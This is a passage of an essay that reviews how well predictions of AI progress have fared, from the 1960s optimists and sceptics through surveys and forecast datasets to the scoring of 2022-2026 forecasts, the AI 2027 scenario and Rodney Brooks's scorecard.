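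The boom came from expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank when many of the systems proved costly to maintain and failed outside narrow conditions.

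The second collapse is often cited as another failure of predictions about human-level AI, but Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement before it was mostly about narrow commercial products. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers, remembering the 1960s, warned colleagues against exaggeration. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Two were Moravec's, and all three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The collapse shows that investors can overestimate a real technology, but it is weak evidence of how well AI researchers predict general intelligence.

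### The sceptics' record

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the most substantial early criticism. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, because he had noticed that early success led to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties. He thought that programs would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people recognise objects through unconscious processes and an awareness of context that programmers could not easily write down as rules. He was right about the methods of the 1960s, and Armstrong and colleagues stress that his reasoning was often right too.

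Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as a limit on computers. He suggested that computers might be near the boundary of what they could do, and that nothing could be done at the time directly towards building intelligent machines. In the long run, he thought, researchers would have to consider non-digital machines. Language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguity and context well. They learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Dreyfus also mocked the chess programs of the day, and he lost a game to a chess program in 1967.

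Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made more measured predictions. In 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might require a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple, describable function. This describes modern neural networks fairly well, except that engineers now simulate them on conventional chips. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from neural networks for a decade or two. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

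John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, shared Shannon's caution, though he said he was no expert on computers. When Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, challenged him at a 1961 panel, he asked how long he would have to wait for their predictions to come true and whether he would live that long. He died in 2002, before they had. Other sceptics had much weaker arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued that a mathematical theorem about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence, but he did not explain why the theorem would not also rule out intelligence in brains.

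Sceptics have also been too pessimistic about particular achievements. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo did so 19 years later. Predictions that human-level AI would not arrive within 20 years have all been right so far, but anyone could have made them without understanding the problem. Dreyfus and Shannon deserve credit for identifying the obstacles, because that is harder to do by luck.

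It is hard to say whether a sensible person at the time would have listened to the sceptics. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI research began as a field, looked like much better authorities than Dreyfus. Shannon was one of them, and others had designed computers or worked on neural networks. They broke the problem into parts and suggested in their proposal that ten people could make a significant advance on at least one part in a summer. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits hindsight makes this difficult to judge.

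### What most researchers expected

The famous quotations come from a handful of people, and the answers in the earliest known survey differ from them. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% answered 20 to 50 years and 42% answered more than 50 years.

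The median answer was therefore 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) observes in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is longer than the 30 to 40 years that respondents gave in almost all later surveys. The poll offered only about five answers, so some people who would have said 35 years may have chosen 50. Even so, the respondents were far from expecting AI within a few years. The dates that a majority of them gave have passed without human-level AI, but 42% have not been proved wrong.

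AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives few details of the poll's method and leaves it unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The respondents had also seen 16 years of slow progress since Dartmouth, so their answers do not show what researchers believed in 1958. When McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, he hoped to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1972 he was telling colleagues that the goal might be five or 500 years away.

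The next surveys came more than 30 years later, and their results differed widely. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists a 2006 poll at a conference marking Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary, in which 82% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away or would never come. The median prediction in a 2009 survey at an AGI conference was 2040. People who attend AGI conferences have usually decided that AGI is worth working on, so they are likely to expect it sooner than other researchers do.

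### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to assess the record systematically. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and collected 257 statements made since 1950 about the future of AI. Ninety-five of them gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive.

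Stuart Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the median answer if the source was a survey. If a forecaster dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He calls some of these choices "somewhat arbitrary" in his 2012 post *AI timeline predictions*. For example, "within thirty years" could be a range or a deadline.

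People writing at about the same time often predicted dates 50 years apart, so most of the forecasters must be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI arrives. More than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that 20 years is soon enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but late enough that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. The pattern is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it.

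Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' predictions were much like non-experts', with 34% of experts' predictions and 39% of non-experts' falling 16 to 25 years ahead. They took this as a sign that expertise adds nothing. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread "expert authority", an entry in the column for how each forecaster reached a date, as a label for experts. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and Brooks each appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Katja Grace had found the error because the data were public.

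Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups were small, but enthusiasts seem much more likely than AI researchers in general to predict AI in about 20 years. In a survey of more than 300 AI and robotics experts and 500 other people, published in 2017, the experts typically expected human-level performance decades later than the non-experts did.

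The mistake does not affect the wide disagreement between forecasters, but the collection had other problems. It counted Michie's poll of more than 60 people as one prediction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed surveys, duplicates and some entries collected in a biased way, and added a few missing predictions, which left 65. All six made before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. Apart from those six, predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits. This is some evidence that forecasters were not responding much to progress, since the expected wait ought to shrink as the event approaches.

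Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people predict a life-saving technology will arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If the law were true, predicted dates would cluster around the end of each forecaster's expected life. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check, or 22%, fell within five years of that point. AI Impacts tested the law by checking whether older forecasters, who have less time left, predicted shorter waits. The correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

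### Which predictions people remember

Even the cleaned collection is a biased sample. Muehlhauser sorted its 65 forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A co-founder of MIRI, which commissioned the search, came from the futurist circle, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Searchers with different connections might have found very different forecasts.

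Public predictions also tend to be earlier than the views people give when asked. Someone who thinks that AI is a century away has little reason to write an article about it, and a journalist has little reason to quote them. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar groups and found that the survey dates were about a decade later, although only about half of the surveys showed a clear difference. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that optimists' tendency to enter the field has a larger effect, of around two decades.

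Early sceptics are also missing because, as Armstrong notes, critics in the first decades of computing usually said that AI was impossible and so gave no date to record. The collection therefore contains no prediction from before the 1990s that AI was more than 50 years away. Anyone who relies on dated predictions will conclude that almost everybody in the 1960s expected AI soon, when many people did not expect it at all.

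Because of these biases, the forecasts that receive the most attention in 2026 are probably earlier than the average informed opinion, as the famous forecasts were in 1965. This is a reason to consult surveys as well as prominent individuals, though it does not show which of them is right.

### Whether past failure counts against present forecasts

The record of failed predictions of human-level AI is weaker evidence against early dates than it seems, although critics often cite it. As long as human-level AI has not arrived, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, whether the real date is next year or the year 3000. Everyone who predicted powered flight by a date before 1903 was also wrong, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss a prediction of 1903 for that reason.

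Past failure is still evidence, because the longer people try without success, the harder the task probably is. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has failed to happen in *n* trials, when nothing else is known. The chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2), and the chance that it happens at least once in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers have tried to build human-level AI since 1956. If each year counts as a trial, there have been 70 failures by 2026, and the rule gives a chance of success of 1/72, or 1.4%, in the next year and 10/81, or about 12%, in the next ten.

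A 12% chance is well below what the AI Futures Project or Patel would accept, so the record of failed predictions, considered alone, is evidence against their views. But 12% is also too high for that record alone to justify confidence that human-level AI won't arrive in the next ten years.

The rule makes the strong assumptions that the chance of success is the same every year and that, before the first trial, every value of that chance from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Applied in 1956, before any failures, it would have given a 91% chance of human-level AI within ten years, which is more optimistic than Simon was. The later figures depend less on the second assumption, but they also depend on what counts as a trial. If the count starts in 2012, when neural networks began to dominate AI research, there have been only 14 failures and the chance for the next ten years is 40%.

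Treating every year alike is also unrealistic, because AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1960. If each trial is instead a unit of research effort, and the next ten years contain as much effort as all the years so far, the rule gives a chance of nearly 50%. But extra effort may achieve less as the easier problems run out, which would make this figure too high.

The rule's most important limitation is that it ignores what the machines can do. It would give the same 12% in 2026 if the best AI system were still a chatbot from the 1960s. Evidence about present systems can change the estimate substantially. If someone starts at 12% and judges AI's recent results in mathematics and programming to be five times as likely if human-level AI is within ten years as they are if it is further away, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to about 41%. If the results are only twice as likely,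 the estimate rises to about 22%. People who start from the same 12% can therefore disagree about how informative the results are, and the history of failed predictions cannot settle that disagreement.

Earlier predictions give reason for caution about that judgement. Simon and Minsky also had evidence from the systems of their day, which could prove theorems and play draughts, and they thought it far more informative than it was. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that such mistakes are easy to make partly because forecasters can often predict progress that needs only more work and money, but cannot predict when someone will have a necessary new idea. Moravec successfully extended a trend in hardware, but he could not use it to predict when anyone would find the right methods. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was achieved this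 November with the help of AI.

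## How forecasts made since 2018 have scored

Forecasts made since 2018 are easier to score than those of the 1960s, because survey organisers now ask many people the same precise question and record their answers before the deadline. Most of these questions are about events a few years away, such as the best score AI will reach on a benchmark by a certain date. Scoring the answers shows which groups have judged the recent pace of progress well and whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate it, but does not directly test long-range forecasts of human-level AI.

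### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other dangers, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the first 38 questions to come due.

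One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

The olympiad result alone would not prove that the superforecasters judged badly, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. But they also gave low probabilities to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks: 9.3% for MATH (competition problems), 7.2% for MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and 20.1% for QuALITY (questions about long passages). The specialists gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to miss all four outcomes, so it is fairer to count one large mistake than four separate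 ones. The specialists made the same mistake, though less badly.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the specialists 600,000.

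Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters' poor results on AI do not reflect a general lack of skill. The typical individual in either group did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

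Forecasts outside the tournament also failed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which professional forecasters greatly underestimated the next year's progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest. In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, machine-learning researchers told AI Impacts that AI was years away from writing a secondary-school history essay.

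### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses 421 people's answers to a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked them to predict where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. The starting scores below include any that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

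| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
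| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The revenue forecast was the furthest off, partly because the survey supplied an outdated figure for OpenAI. The true starting total was about $6.4 billion, but even someone who started there and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

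These respondents were not typical of AI researchers, and even less typical of the public. Most were early in their careers and came to the survey through AI Digest's followers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Despite these unusually high expectations, their benchmark forecasts were about right, and they expected only half the revenue that the companies achieved.

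The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, puts similar questions to a broader group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from November and December 2025 for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, so the experts were too cautious. But GPT-5.2 solved only five of the set's 15 problems, and a test this small exaggerates the speed of the change. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them.

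In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd includes his own mistakes, such as predicting that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His 2026 prediction was higher than most of the panel's, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

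Other panel forecasts were also too low. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Most panellists thought people would use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%.

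Changes to a benchmark can make forecasts harder to score. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The panellists made their forecasts about the uncorrected version, on which a score of 94% may have been impossible. Most of the low forecasts were still wrong, because AI had passed them on the uncorrected version by the end of 2025.

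### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest recorded miss is in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers on when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054, some 30 years away. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

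Forecasters who answered later and on easier terms did only a little better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), reports a 60% chance by 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports 20% by 2030. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having an original idea.

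A few people expected too much too soon. *2025 in AI predictions*, by jessicata, records that the technologist Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025. The 1% forecast was sensible for the first half of 2025, but anyone who inferred from it that such proofs were decades away would have been badly wrong.

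Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who got the timing right. In July 2025 he predicted that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

The 2026 results are too many to be a fluke. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, list the Erdős unit distance conjecture, two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis among the problems resolved with substantial help from AI. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can now produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human intervention.

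Forecasters may have to wait years for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) to resolve, because it requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The Riemann proof fails the first condition because a mathematician worked on it with Claude. The median forecast among the 17 people who answered was December 2035, and a few more years of delay at journals would make it look more accurate than it was by moving the resolution closer to that date.

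### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains enough dated numbers for readers to check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so AI took a year to make about eight months of the scenario's progress. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. In October, Todd estimated overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

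The average combines some very different results. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion, far above the $38 billion predicted for the leading company.

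How well AI 2027 predicted growth in time horizons depends on which of its curves is used. Progress was 1.04 times the pace in a central version of its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error that made its curve steeper.

The scenario also described the AI agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and predicted that assistants that order food or manage spreadsheets would struggle to attract users. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most such descriptions about right. Descriptions are easier to get right than numerical forecasts, but these were less obvious in April 2025 than they seem now.

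*AI 2027* has done better than most expert surveys, although it predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd notes that the scenario showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. In February 2026 the grading seemed to support those later dates. If the 65% pace continued, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. By November, new evidence had persuaded the group to move its dates earlier again.

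### Promises by company leaders

Company leaders have usually predicted advances too early. In 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human next year". jessicata judges this mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as being smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". It had not arrived by early December 2026.

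Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 10 March 2025 that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months and that it might be writing "essentially all" of it within twelve, as quoted by Think AI Prompt. Both jessicata and the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) count the 90% prediction as a miss. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 90% of new code by November 2026, at most 14 months after Amodei's deadline. He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code written professionally worldwide, Anthropic's figures do not show that the prediction has come true yet.

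Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in January 2025 that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". The AI Forecast Ledger lists this as another miss, though Altman had said only that it "may" happen. Programmers were already paying for agents in 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of over $500 million by September. The prediction was clearly true at the AI companies by late 2026, when OpenAI's research staff were using several days of agent work for each day of their own, but the evidence for ordinary companies is weaker.

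When a company leader says that something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in six to 18. This rule fits Amodei's prediction fairly well. For Musk's August 2026 forecast about digital work, it would give a date between the end of 2027 and August 2030. But the rule is based on only 18 months of unusually fast progress, and it can't be used for a promise as broad as Musk's in 2024.

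The deadline for Anthropic's most ambitious forecast is near. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027*. The proofs of 2026 are good evidence for the forecast in mathematics, but it also covers biology, engineering and most other fields.

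Some sceptics have also forecast correctly over the same period. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would manage more than four of his ten tasks by the end of that year, and jessicata judges that he was right.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has kept the longest public record of any sceptic. His 2018 predictions cover self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and he has promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are dated "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, some "by" (BY) a given year, and a few both. Others are marked "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that his predictions held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

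| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo, the largest operator, served five major cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
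| A robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle into a house | NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | Almost no city has considered it |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Both operators have paused flights |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Brooks counts large language models |

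In July, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had passed because he judged that too little time remained for anything to change. All six "no earlier than" (NET) predictions held. The seventh, the BY date for tourist flights, failed.

That result is unsurprising, because a NET prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated date. It succeeds even if the event comes decades later or never happens. Suppose that an invention is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 20 years. Someone who says it won't arrive in the first five has a 75% chance of being right, while someone who names a particular four-year period has a 20% chance. If there is also an even chance that the invention never arrives, those chances become 87.5% and 10%. A forecaster with no insight could therefore build an excellent record by predicting that each ambitious technology will arrive no earlier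 than next year.

Brooks took a risk with his 2018 predictions. Some readers took offence at the one about electric cars because it seemed so pessimistic, and many companies were promising driverless taxis and crewed flights to Mars much sooner than he predicted. He deserves credit where other informed people expected the event sooner. But a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction doesn't test whether he knew how long something would take. Brooks now thinks a robot that can physically help old people is "much, much further away" than 2028, and his prediction will count as accurate however long it takes.

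Brooks's least convincing success concerns language models. He predicted a widely accepted advance beyond deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), but language models are themselves a product of deep learning. Brooks says that he was lucky with the date and had no idea the advance would be language models. He also predicted that, by 2020, the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories could appear even while deep learning continued to improve.

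In 2025 Brooks added the label "hemming and hawing" to his scoring. It covers events that resemble something he had said would take much longer, but that he thinks fall short of what companies had promised. His main example is Waymo. Its cars carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff give instructions when the cars get stuck, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. Brooks had predicted that no driverless taxi would let passengers choose where to get in and out in a major US city before 2032. On an ordinary reading, Waymo did this years earlier. The distinction between a car that drives itself and one that sometimes needs help is real, but Brooks introduced the label after Waymo had begun offering this service, and using it lets him avoid counting his prediction as wrong.

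He has also relaxed a definition in his prediction about 50 cities by accepting services that depend on remote staff, which makes it easier for Waymo to prove him wrong. He has left the original wording of the predictions in place, so readers can judge borderline cases for themselves.

### Capability, money and the physical world

AI's measured abilities have run ahead of forecasts by superforecasters, the public and most AI researchers, but not ahead of those by the people with the highest expectations. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks overall. Many people leave out this exception when they sum up the results, saying that AI's abilities have run ahead of forecasts while its physical and economic effects have lagged behind.

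Optimists were closer to right in a disagreement about when AI would predict world events as well as the best human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, the statistician Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up on the institute's own benchmark.

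In a second comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best AI systems. Their lead was 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. Four of the professionals individually beat every AI system. Either way, Cowen's estimate was much closer.

The physical half of the generalisation also holds up fairly well. Hydrogen, carbon capture, electric cars in the United States and household robots have all made slower progress than many people expected. Brooks notes one exception, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of about 38% a year for eight years. He had made no forecast about Falcon 9 and says the growth surprised him.

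The claim about economic effects is only partly right. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models have become impressive as quickly as optimists predicted, but useful only as quickly as pessimists predicted. Epoch largely agrees but points out that revenue grew faster than either side expected. Customers are spending tens of billions of dollars on AI, which suggests that they find it useful. But total output and employment have changed little, and Todd and most others on the panel were right not to expect AI to have large effects on either by 2026. Effects on the wider economy have lagged behind what AI can do and behind the boldest promises.

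### Who grades the forecasts

People with a stake in the result did much of this scoring. Lifland and Kokotajlo had to decide how to average their predictions. Averaging by category put progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging over individual predictions put it at 75–84%. They used the lower range for their headline, which is reassuring. They also had to estimate how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, and later lowered that estimate. Nobody measured the true value, so outsiders cannot check this part of the grading.

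Scores depend more on which forecasts are graded than on who grades them. jessicata finds that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, while Todd finds that almost everyone underestimated it. Both can be right, because jessicata collected striking public statements and Todd relied mainly on surveys. Public statements tend to be bolder than survey answers, as they were in earlier decades. The AI Forecast Ledger follows what it calls the loudest predictions. Of the five it had settled by August 2026, the only success was the olympiad gold medal, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

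Forecasters also choose their own questions. Brooks nearly included a prediction that the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency. Bitcoin was trading above $12,000 at the time and has not fallen near $200 since. Leaving the prediction out was wise, and it also kept a wrong forecast off his record.

An assessment of a forecast can also become outdated quickly. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected superintelligence around the end of the decade. It found that AI had met his benchmark predictions, but that revenue was well behind his rough projection of $100 billion a year. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of roughly $45 billion a year. By July, according to Todd's figures, that rate had reached $100 billion.

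### From short-range accuracy to human-level AI

So far, the people who predicted benchmark scores best don't agree about human-level AI. If they did, their view would deserve extra weight. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

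Two people can expect the same test scores and draw different conclusions from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose forecasts for human-level AI differed by decades, largely because they disagreed about how much we can learn from benchmarks. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas a researcher at an AI company has to work within millions of lines of existing code. We can't use correct forecasts of RE-Bench scores to determine whether Lifland or Erdil is right about how much this difference matters.

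Longer-range successes would be better evidence, but there are very few. Williams cites Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Five years is a long time in AI, so that record is a good reason to take his present forecast seriously. However, many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers remember the account that came closest. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

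Many forecasters have already corrected for past underestimates, so moving every current forecast earlier is a worse rule than it would have been in 2022. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he placed them halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that he had stopped doing this by the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project's latest dates already take the surprises of 2026 into account, so moving them earlier would count the same evidence twice. The correction makes more sense for the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, whose respondents had seen none of this evidence.

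The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030. One remaining question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

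## Whether success on tests shows general ability

Sceptics have long objected that success at a task is much weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. The objection was right about the AI of 2017. It applies much less to the systems of 2026, although it still has force for work that is hard to check.

### Performance and competence

People judge one another's general competence from performance on a single task, and Brooks (2017) thinks they go wrong when they judge machines the same way. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us clear directions, we assume that the stranger can also explain how to pay on the bus. If a shop assistant sends us to the garden tools when we ask for electrical fittings, we ask someone else our next question. These guesses about people usually work because human abilities occur together in familiar combinations.

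His example is a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could often label such a picture correctly, but they could not answer any questions. A person who could label it would also know what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play.

Brooks made a similar point about exams in 2018. In 1961, a program by James Slagle, a doctoral student of Marvin Minsky's, outperformed MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam but could do nothing else. Examiners write questions for people and rely, often without thinking about it, on the fact that a student who can answer them understands the surrounding subject. Brooks was "supremely confident" that AI would need more than fifty years to meet the requirements for an MIT degree.

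He also blames "suitcase words", Minsky's term for words that hold many meanings. Learning to use chopsticks, for instance, is very different from learning a tune or one's way around a city. A reader who hears that a machine has learned a game imagines it learning as a person would, but in 2017 engineers had to prepare the data and design the system for each new problem. Brooks lists 22 verbs that mislead in this way, including "understand", "read", "plan" and "imagine".

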